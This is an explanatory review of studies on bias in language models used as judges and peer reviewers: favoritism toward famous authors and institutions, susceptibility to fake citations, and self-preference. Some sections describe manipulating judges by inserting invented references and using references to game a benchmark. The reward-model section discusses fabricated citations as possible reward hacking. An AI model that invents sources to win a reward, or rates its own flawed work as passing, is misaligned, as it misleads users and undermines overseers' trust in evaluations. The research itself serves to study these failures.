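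### Four models instead of one

In April 2025, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues released a new version of *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* with a largely new experiment. They tested four models on 330 papers from 110 journals. Each paper had 27 versions: ten with top economists' names, ten with random names, six with an institution and one anonymous. Each model rated each version once, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), giving 8,910 ratings per model.

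In the old design, only 30 of the 9,030 submissions were anonymous. Those 30 scored about half a point lower than papers by lower-ranked economists, but with so few papers the true gap could have been close to zero or nearly a full point. The new design fixed this weakness by including an anonymous version of every paper. The table shows how much each label changed the rating compared with that version.

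| Model | Top men | Top women | Random men | Random women | MIT | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.12 | +0.08 |

Three of the four models clearly favored famous economists. The random names help to separate the effect of fame from the effect of having any name at all. With Gemma and Llama, a random name made almost no difference, so nearly all of the increase comes from who the author is. With GPT-4o Mini, a random name raised the score slightly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' estimates of this effect are statistically significant for both men and women, although they write that random names had no detectable effect. After subtracting it,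 a famous name still raised GPT-4o Mini's score by about a quarter of a point.

Llama's smaller increase may understate its preference, because its ratings had little room to rise. In the study's main experiment, on anonymous papers, they averaged 5.72 out of 6.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did not rate papers with famous names higher than anonymous ones, so an audit that varied only names would have found almost no bias in this model. But it rated papers from MIT 0.12 points higher than anonymous ones and papers from Chulalongkorn University in Thailand 0.15 points lower. The 0.26-point gap between the two universities was the largest among the four models.

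Pataranutaporn and colleagues also report that GPT-4o Mini, Gemma and Llama scored top women lower than top men. But the five women may be less famous than the five men. Random women's names scored no lower than random men's in these three models, which suggests that fame explains at least part of the gap.

The new version dropped the lower-ranked economists, so on its own it can't show whether the models favor famous economists or favor any real economist over a made-up person. The January results suggest that fame matters, at least for GPT-4o Mini, which treated lower-ranked economists and random names alike. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites a 2026 version of the study as showing that "some models" favor prominent authors and institutions, which fairly describes the table.

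A model can have learned an author's reputation without having learned what became of a particular paper. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether recent finance papers were later published. For 90% of the papers, it answered that it didn't know, even when the prompt named the real authors. In the experiments with false names, there was no such paper by the named author to remember.

### Credentials that the prompt supplies

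The cleanest test of the second route describes the author's standing without giving a name. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 to five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used four versions of the prompt. One described the author as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications," another as a mid-career researcher, and a third as a senior researcher, well known in the field, with more than 100,000 citations. The fourth had no author line.

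Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher for the most distinguished author than for the least distinguished, with a difference of 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such increase.

The conference's scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so an average rise of half a point means that, on balance, about one paper in four moved up a step. One step can take a paper from borderline reject (4) to weak accept (6). The models also used a narrow part of the scale. They gave between 4.3 and 5.6 to papers that human reviewers had rated 2.7 on average, and between 5.7 and 6.5 to papers that humans had rated 6.4. Half a point is more than a fifth of the gap between these two groups, which was at most 2.2 points for any model.

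Averaged over the five models, the version with no author line scored between the other two versions, so a distinguished record seems to raise a paper's score and a thin one seems to lower it.

Zhao and colleagues also varied how much of the paper the models saw. If the models used reputation only because they were unsure of a paper's quality, which would be sensible, it should have mattered less when they could read more. The average score gap between the most and least distinguished author was 0.39 points with the abstract alone, 0.32 with the introduction added and 0.32 with the full main text. Reputation mattered almost as much with the full text, which makes it harder to believe that the models used it only for that reason.

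The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. Zhao and colleagues report gaps of 0.32 and 0.18 points in two comparisons for what appears to be the same setting. Their two extremes are also very far apart, as in the publication-record experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues.

### Both routes in one study

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tested the effect of famous names and made-up CVs on the same four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models scored abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, ranging from the clarity of the research question to grammar.

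The CV experiments used 500 abstracts, 100 each from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. Each model scored each abstract with only the first author's name, then with an invented strong CV, and then with an invented weak one. The fame experiment used 1,000 other abstracts. Each model scored these with no author, then with one of 100 famous researchers from the same field listed as first author.

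- Weak CVs lowered scores, and did so more consistently than the other cues raised them. Claude and Mixtral reacted most, and Llama 3 8B showed no significant effect overall.
- Famous names raised scores. The effect was strong in Llama 3 70B, except in computer science and economics, and consistent in Claude. It was moderate in the other two models.
- Strong CVs had the weakest effect. They raised scores most in Llama 3 70B and moderately in Llama 3 8B, with no significant change in Mixtral or Claude.

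Sajeva and Merialdo conclude that models lower scores for low standing more reliably than they raise them for high standing. Their method makes it hard to tell whether this is true. Many abstracts already had the top score on several criteria, so a strong CV couldn't raise those scores. They therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth.

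This selection can produce the expected result without any bias. Suppose that adding any text to a prompt changes some scores slightly, in no particular direction. The lowest-scoring abstracts will include many that happened to score too low with the original prompt, so their scores will tend to rise when the prompt changes. The highest scores will tend to fall for the same reason. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. Sajeva and Merialdo ran each experiment twice and got identical scores, but that shows only that the same prompt gives the same score. A neutral CV would have shown how much scores move when the added text doesn't signal high or low status.

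They also report averages over all the abstracts, which avoid the selection problem, but scores near the top of the scale again have little room to rise. Bonuses and penalties don't have an equal chance of appearing in either analysis.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. Ten criteria, four models and five fields allow up to 200 tests per experiment. At the study's 5% threshold, about ten of 200 would look significant by chance. An isolated result for one criterion in one field is therefore weak evidence, though a pattern across many criteria is more credible.

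Llama 3 8B wrote all the CVs, and the only two models that responded significantly to the strong ones were Llama 3 8B and the larger Llama 3 model. Perhaps strong CVs influence these models more when a Llama model wrote them. Repeating the experiment with CVs from a different model would test this.

### Are larger models more easily swayed?

Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they have learned more about authors and institutions. They describe Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the four models, as the most resistant overall.

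Their results only partly support the claim that larger models react more. Llama 3 8B was the least affected by weak CVs, but strong CVs affected it more than they affected Mixtral or Claude. The four models also differ in company, training data and design, and Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two Llama models are the best comparison because they belong to the same family. The larger one reacted more in all three experiments, which supports the claim, but this is only one pair.

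A model's size may make some difference to prestige bias within a family, but it is a poor guide when choosing between models from different companies. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' affiliation experiment, the two Llama 3.1 models barely differed, while QwQ, with less than half as many parameters as the larger Llama, showed a much stronger preference.

The proposed explanation also fits famous names better than invented CVs. A famous name can affect a model's score only if the model recognizes it, and a larger model probably recognizes more names. An invented CV requires no prior knowledge of the author because the prompt describes the whole career. However, mentioning a leading university in a CV helps only if the model associates that university with prestige, and Sajeva and Merialdo chose Llama 3 8B to write the CVs partly because it more often named real universities.

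## Do fake citations sway LLM judges?

Fake citations can sway LLM judges, though not always toward the answer that cites them. When asked to pick the true answer, judges often choose a false one that cites an invented study. In other tests, adding references to an answer made little difference on average or lowered its score.

Authority bias is a change in score caused by citations or signs of expertise that add no evidence. Most experimenters test for it with made-up references, because a genuine one can be real evidence. A book that doesn't exist can't support anything, so a judge that prefers an answer because it cites such a book shows authority bias.

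### The basic test

To test whether fake citations sway an LLM judge, experimenters ask it to compare two answers to the same question, then add an invented reference to the worse answer and ask again to see if the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this test on both people and models in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). They found both vulnerable, in varying degrees, to a set of manipulations that included fake references.

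Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, repeated the test on six models later that year. (This is a different team from the Ye and colleagues who put Turing laureates' names on papers.) They took 150 pairs of answers from human-preference datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo invent books, quotations from famous people and web addresses as sources. In their example, they add a page reference to a nonexistent book on comparing decimals to the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8.

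The table shows how often each judge's verdict changed, calculated as 100% minus the reported share of verdicts that stayed the same. The last column shows how often the verdict changed when the judge was given an identical prompt twice.

| Judge | Book (%) | Quotation (%) | Web address (%) | Average (%) | Identical rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 37.2 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 33.8 | 9.4 |
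| Qwen2 72B | 21.5 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.0 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 23.5 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.4 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its verdict least often when a fake citation was added, but GPT-4 Turbo showed the smallest increase over reruns with unchanged inputs, at one percentage point. The increase was 5 points for Claude, 9 for GLM-4, 12 to 14 for Qwen2 and GPT-4o, and 24 for ChatGPT. These differences are approximate because the reruns used a larger set of 439 pairs.

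Web addresses changed the fewest verdicts in all six models. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because they are short and familiar. The gap between web addresses and books is only about two verdicts in 150 for GPT-4 Turbo, but about 15 for GLM-4. The pattern is more believable because it appears in all six models.

The bigger problem is that the table counts changes in both directions. A judge that turned against an answer because of its dubious reference would look just as unstable as one that the reference persuaded. The experiment shows that fake citations change verdicts, but these figures don't show how often the change favored the cited answer.

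### References that backfire

A month earlier, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had asked in *Style Outweighs Substance* whether a developer could cheat on a benchmark by stuffing a model's answers with references. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the references were real.

They tried two versions of the trick. In the first, they sorted the benchmark's questions into 11 broad subjects, such as web development, and added reputable references on the subject to the end of each answer. In the second, they looked up how GPT-4 had answered each question, found five to seven references related to that answer, and spread them through the text in a formal academic style.

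Both versions backfired, lowering the model's score by 49% and 48% respectively. GPT-4o-mini often called the references "unnecessary" and gave them as its reason for a lower mark.

These are percentages of the model's original score, which may have been very low. Elsewhere in the paper, a Llama model trained on what appears to be the same data scored only 4.3 out of 100 with a stronger judge. Halving a score like that would lower it by about two points. The result is good evidence that the trick didn't work, but weaker evidence that references substantially lower scores.

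### Relevance, placement or the judge's task?

The relevance of the fake references doesn't seem to explain why the two studies got different results. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its fake sources to fit the answers, while Feuer and colleagues admit that their subject-level references didn't always match the answers. But the score fell by almost the same amount in their second version, which used more relevant references and placed them differently, so placement doesn't seem to explain the drop either. This test is imperfect because the second set of references matched GPT-4's answers and not necessarily the answers in which they appeared.

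The number of references and the judge's instructions are more promising explanations. Five to seven academic references are a lot for a chatbot's reply to a programming question. The judge's instructions in the standard Arena-Hard-Auto prompt also include considering whether an answer is concise, meaning "not verbose or excessive," so a judge that marks down an answer for many unrequested references is arguably following them.

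The effect of fake authority also depends on the task. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave five models two kinds of judging task. One was to choose between two answers that people had already compared, and the other was to pick the correct answer to an exam question from ten options. In both, the researchers added a statement that lent false authority to a wrong answer. The table shows averages across the five models.

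| Task | Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Emerton | 66 | 74 | 14 |
| Preference pairs | Orca | 71 | 73 | 10 |
| Preference pairs | Python code | 75 | 74 | 9 |
| Preference pairs | Truthfulness | 65 | 64 | 8 |
| Exam questions | Mathematics | 61 | 47 | 44 |
| Exam questions | Chemistry | 55 | 39 | 56 |
| Exam questions | History | 68 | 51 | 35 |
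| Exam questions | Psychology | 77 | 66 | 26 |

False authority lowered the judges' accuracy by 11 to 17 points on the exam questions but barely lowered it on the preference pairs. On the Emerton pairs, accuracy rose. With only two answers, every changed verdict either corrects a mistake or makes one. If 14 verdicts in 100 changed and accuracy rose by 8 points, then about 11 changes went against the answer with the false authority and only 3 favored it.

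Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may have prompted the models to check the answer more carefully. The rise may also be partly due to chance. The same five models averaged 73% and 69% on the unmanipulated Emerton pairs in two of the paper's other experiments, so the starting figure of 66% looks unusually low. The losses on exam questions are larger than these differences between experiments.

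*Justice or Prejudice?* also drew on all four preference datasets, which is a further reason not to assume that every changed verdict in that study favored the answer with the fake citation.

Unlike the pairs, the exam questions have ten options and one correct answer, and many are hard. Wang and colleagues think that models defer to authority when they are unsure of the facts. In a chemistry example they examined, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, dropped a correct answer in favor of the one with the citation. A single example can't establish this explanation, but the explanation fits the results better than a general preference for citations would.

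Reasoning before answering protected models inconsistently. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 lost 3 points, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning, lost 27. In history, they lost 17 and 18 points. A smaller reasoning model built from Llama 3.3 lost 32 points in history, compared with 17 for Llama 3.3.

### More recent judges

The judges in these experiments are now old. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested three newer ones. Each judge chose which of two answers was correct for 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. A Llama model had rewritten the wrong answers to include fake studies and academic jargon. One cites "Sokolov et al." as having documented in 2021 that phones die if charged past 100%.

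Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Google's Gemma 4 26B 51.0%. Gemma would have done about as well by tossing a coin. Even Claude, the best of the three, chose the false answer in 106 cases out of 500. (Warning the judges about fake citations reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.)

The experiment has no version with the original answers, so it can't show directly how many of the errors the citations caused. The Llama model also rewrote the correct answers to sound casual or unsure, which could have lost them some votes. Another test in the same paper also used TruthfulQA and made the correct answers sound unsure, but it gave the wrong answers confident wording instead of citations. Accuracy in that test was 99.0% for Claude, 92.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 92.8% for Gemma. The judges could evidently identify the correct answer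 to most such questions, so the citations probably caused most of the additional errors in the first experiment.

A judge can make an error without trusting a fake source. One question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The "wrong" answer is that Wakefield documented a link with vaccination in 1998. The paper, which the journal later retracted, was real and did claim such a link. A judge could choose this answer because it addresses the question more directly, without believing that vaccines cause autism.

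These results make it hard to argue that the problem disappears in better models. They also fit the idea that the task matters, since a false source can have more influence when the judge is asked which answer is true than when it is asked which is nicer to read. An unchecked reference is now a poor sign of truth, because language models can produce a convincing reference to anything in seconds. One could still defend the judge's reliance on references, since it had no way to look anything up and a specific source is usually a good sign when the author is human.

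### Citations and reward models

A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reward model gave higher scores to outputs with citations without checking them, the other model could learn to invent citations.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared three ordinary LLM judges and one reward model, Skywork-Critic-70B, with human experts in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Their larger dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons of answers, with citations, to scientific questions. They estimated how an answer's chance of winning changed with the number and diversity of its citations, holding length and some other features constant. Diversity means how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources, so four citations to four papers score higher than four to the same paper.

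People slightly preferred answers with more diverse citations and answers with fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance. All four models showed a stronger preference for diversity than people did, with a 5.2- to 7.5-point higher chance of winning. None showed a significant preference for more citations, and Skywork strongly preferred fewer, with a 12.8-point lower chance of winning for answers with one standard deviation more citations. These are correlations, so some unmeasured feature of answers with many citations may explain them.

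Hou and colleagues also ran a true experiment on a second dataset of 169 comparisons. They damaged the reference list of one answer and left its text alone:

- Impossible future publication years, wrong past years and scrambled titles each made all four models less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points.
- Swapping the web addresses, so that each title pointed to another paper's page, cost only 2 to 4 points. The drop was significant for two of the four models.
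- Wrong past years did more harm than future years in every model, although a future year is an obvious error and a wrong past year can look perfectly normal.

The models therefore respond to the contents of a reference list, but not as a fact-checker would. A fact-checker should find an article with a future date more suspicious than one from 2009. The random years may have made the sources look out of date, though the experiment doesn't test this.

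A reward model could easily be worse than Skywork. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a deliberately naive one that used only surface features of citations and had no information about whether the sources existed. When comparing outputs from models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, it scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. Yet fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after.

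So an evaluator that counts sources without checking them would have rewarded the models that invented more of them. That doesn't show that real reward models caused the models to invent sources. Naboulsi notes that the models could have produced the same results simply by following instructions, and that finding out which explanation is right would require changing the reward during training.

### Responding to a claim

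The largest experiment on fake citations gives models a different task. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that each pair a claim with a source. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half are true and half are false, and within each group, half come with a real citation and half with a fabricated one. The researchers also presented each claim without a citation.

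The model responds to the claim and doesn't compare rival answers or give a score. The outcome is the hallucination rate, the share of responses that a second model, Qwen3-8B, labels as containing false information. Qwen3-8B is told whether the claim is true and gives each response a single yes-or-no label. Refusals don't count. Two researchers also labeled 1,500 responses by hand and agreed with each other on about 91% of them, but the paper doesn't make clear how often Qwen3-8B agreed with them.

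Real and fabricated citations each raised the hallucination rate in all seven models, averaged over true and false claims. The effect was largest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Compared with the same claims without a citation, the rate rose by 22.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 19.6 for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.2 for Gemma 4 31B, and 3 to 4 for the other three. Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models.

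Khurana and colleagues describe this as pressure from authority, but they report that the models became more likely to deny a true claim when it came with a citation. Deference to authority should have the opposite effect. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the hallucination rate in Llama, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini by 6.5 to 13.9 points. These three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, which made them more accurate on false claims but less accurate on true ones.

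Suspicion explains the other models' results less well. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, fabricated citations raised the rate on false claims too, by up to 4.6 points. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed. A yes-or-no label also can't distinguish a model that denies a true claim from one that makes some other mistake in its response.

Some of the suspicion may have been justified. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so a medical journal might be cited for a point of law. These mismatched citations usually did more harm than matching ones. When DeepSeek V3.2 assessed legal claims, its hallucination rate was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. But Claude Haiku 4.5 responded almost identically to both kinds. For general knowledge, the "real" citations were always mismatched, because the researchers had to take them from the other three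 fields.

Placement also mattered. Opening with the source, as in "According to…", was the worst or second-worst format for five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and year was the least harmful for six.

Citing a fake article in *Nature* had about the same effect as citing one in an obscure journal. Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 publication venues into four tiers, and no model's hallucination rate differed by more than 3.7 points between tiers. No model's rate rose or fell steadily with prestige either. This is compatible with the small advantage that LLM reviewers give to prestigious universities. A reviewer grades a whole paper, where a slight preference can move a borderline score, while AuthorityBench records only whether a response to a single claim contains an error.

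## Do LLM judges favour their own work?

LLM judges often pick their own answers over other models' answers, but mostly for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. Sometimes the judge's answer is better, and sometimes the question is so hard that the judge can't tell which answer is right. Once researchers account for both, a small preference remains in some models. Judges also give higher scores to work the prompt describes as their own, even when another model produced it.

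Self-preference means that a judge scores its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. Counting how often a judge chooses its own answers isn't enough to show self-preference, because those answers may be the best ones.

### The early finding

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include summaries by people. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model, both unlabelled, and asked in separate prompts which summary it preferred and which it had written.

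The score for each question is the average probability that the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no lean either way. GPT-4's preference score was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 stayed close to 0.5 on both. GPT-4 was also the best at recognizing its own summaries, with 73.5% accuracy.

Panickssery and colleagues had no independent measure of which summaries were better, so they argue indirectly that quality can't explain all of the models' preference for their own summaries. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. If the two models had agreed about quality, the scores would have added up to exactly 1.

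But the two scores could also add up to more than 1 if one judge were unbiased and the other incompetent. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places, so its score of about 0.5 mostly reflects their order. If GPT-4's summaries were better and it correctly scored them 0.9, the total would be 1.4 without either model favouring its own work.

### Does recognition cause preference?

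Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) to pick out its own summaries, using examples from 500 XSUM articles. On other XSUM articles, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90, although the training included no questions about which summary was better. On CNN/DailyMail, which this training didn't cover, the preference score rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

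Any fine-tuning might have changed the model's preferences, so the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. When these copies became better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, their preference for those summaries rose or fell by a similar amount. Across all the fine-tuned models, the relationship between self-recognition and self-preference was roughly linear.

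GPT-3.5 may simply have learned in training to pick the summary it wrote, even when asked which it preferred, which would weaken this apparently strong evidence of causation. Both questions showed two summaries and asked for "1" or "2". After training, the model picked its own summary in both orders for 84.8% of XSUM pairs when asked which it had written, and for 85.1% when asked which it preferred. Panickssery and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence for their hypothesis, not proof.

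Later studies also cast doubt on how well models recognize their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues, who used different prompts and found that models asked to identify their own answer picked the one that seemed best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that most were less than 90% accurate at saying whether they had written a text. If each model wrote a tenth of the texts, a model could reach 90% by always answering no. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than chance.

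### Do judges just like predictable text?

A judge could favour its own text without recognising the text as its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text that is predictable to them, and that a model's own text is usually the most predictable to it. They measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive word.

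Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight models judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. The researchers use the difference between these rates, 0.52, as their bias score, and GPT-4's was the highest of the eight. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user.

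The score may exaggerate GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs and the other answer in 278. If voters picked the worse answer even one time in 20, about 100 of those 278 votes would be mistakes, and GPT-4 would look biased for judging those pairs correctly.

Wataoka and colleagues tested whether predictability explains the bias by grouping pairs of answers by how much more predictable the judge found one than the other. Four of the six models they could test favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the predictable answer was the judge's own or another model's, which is hard to explain if judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. But the researchers couldn't get perplexities, their measure of predictability, for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, the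 judge with the largest bias.

### When the judge's answer is better

Differences in answer quality can hide a judge's bias or make a fair judge look biased. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show both effects with four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges from each family compared answers from all four, but no judge evaluated its own answers, so the experiment measures whether judges favour their own family. Each comparison split one point between two answers.

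The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by about 0.08 points, compared with the scores from three other judges. Qwen answers averaged 0.62 points from the Qwen judge and 0.54 from the other three, while Yi answers averaged 0.50 from the Yi judge and 0.42 from the other three. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other answers is misleading because the answers differed in quality. The Qwen judge gave other answers an average of 0.46, but this gap overstates its bias because Qwen's answers were good. The Yi judge gave other answers the same 0.50 it gave Yi's, which hides its bias because Yi's answers were weak.

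With this correction, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The preference was just as strong when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on a sample of the pairs. Text from their own family was also much more predictable to the judges. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%, which supports Wataoka and colleagues' explanation but leaves some of the preference unexplained.

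A more direct way to account for answer quality is to use questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested fake references, did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* with mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, a judge showed legitimate self-preference if it chose its own correct answer and harmful self-preference if it chose its own wrong one.

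Most self-preference in strong models was legitimate. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to stick to them more often.

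The 86% and 73% are averages that weight all seven rivals equally, although stronger rivals supply more of the cases in which the rival is right and the judge is wrong. Against GPT-4o, the figures were 53% in mathematics and 21% on the multiple-choice questions. Qwen therefore accepted most of GPT-4o's corrections on the multiple-choice questions, but almost none from the weakest rivals.

### When the judge can't tell

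A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own answer because it can't recognise the right one, not because it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the other model's answer just as often, its votes for its own answer don't show self-preference.

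They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. For open-ended tasks such as summarizing, they used verdicts from other models to decide which answer was worse. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the difference between the judge's votes for its own worse answer and for another model's.

| Judge | Task | Items | Votes for own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's (points) |
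|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 58 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple choice | 50 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 145 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 50 | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 104 | 47.2 | −22.8 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 59 | 49.2 | −17.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers just as often. GPT-4, the main example in the original study, was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

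Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty and 10.4% to self-preference proper. Once uncertainty was accounted for, about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. But judges differed widely, and the two largest models in the table still favored their own wrong answers by around 20 points on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers say they don't dispute that self-preference exists.

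The control isn't perfect, because two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. A judge that treats a false claim as true will probably accept any answer that repeats it, and its own wrong answer is especially likely to repeat that claim. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so shared mistakes probably don't explain all of the remaining self-preference.

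They also rechecked Chen and colleagues' finding that judges favor their own wrong answers less when they reason before deciding. With the new control, reasoning reduced this bias in some judges but increased it in several Qwen models.

### Newer judges and objective criteria

Self-preference hasn't disappeared in newer models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether outputs met specific criteria that a program had already checked, such as passing a particular software test. The researchers compared how often a judge passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models.

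On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. On simpler criteria, such as whether a text avoided commas, most judges slightly favoured their own work, but the difference was statistically significant for only two judges.

GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 seldom passed other models' failures and so even a modest number of errors about its own code produces a large ratio. Its verdicts were right on 97% of the programming criteria. GPT-5 is also likely to miss the bugs that remain in its code because it already missed them while writing. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they account for task difficulty and judge quality, but a bug can be unusually hard for one particular model to detect.

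They also tested the judges on medical conversations, where many criteria are matters of opinion, such as whether the tone is appropriate. Self-preference shifted models' overall scores there by up to 10 points, which could change how they rank.

### Judging choices instead of writing

All these experiments use text, so style, predictability and quality are hard to separate. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by having models judge selections of story elements. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked, 30 times, the 20 it considered most useful for writing one story. The models wrote no stories, and every selection used sentences from the same list, so the wording couldn't reveal which model had made it.

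The models' selections still differed in recognizable ways. A simple statistical classifier identified which of the ten models had made a given selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The ten models then judged all 300 selections three times each, without being told who had made them. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much its elements depended on each other, and whether those elements added up to a story worth telling. The table shows the average scores for the five judges with a statistically significant gap.

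| Judge | Own selections | Others' selections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Nearly all the other judges gave Kimi K2.6's selections some of their highest scores, so Kimi would have rated them well above average even if it had judged them exactly as the others did. This explains at least part of its apparent preference for itself, which is more than a point. The same goes for GPT-5.5, whose selections were also popular with other judges.

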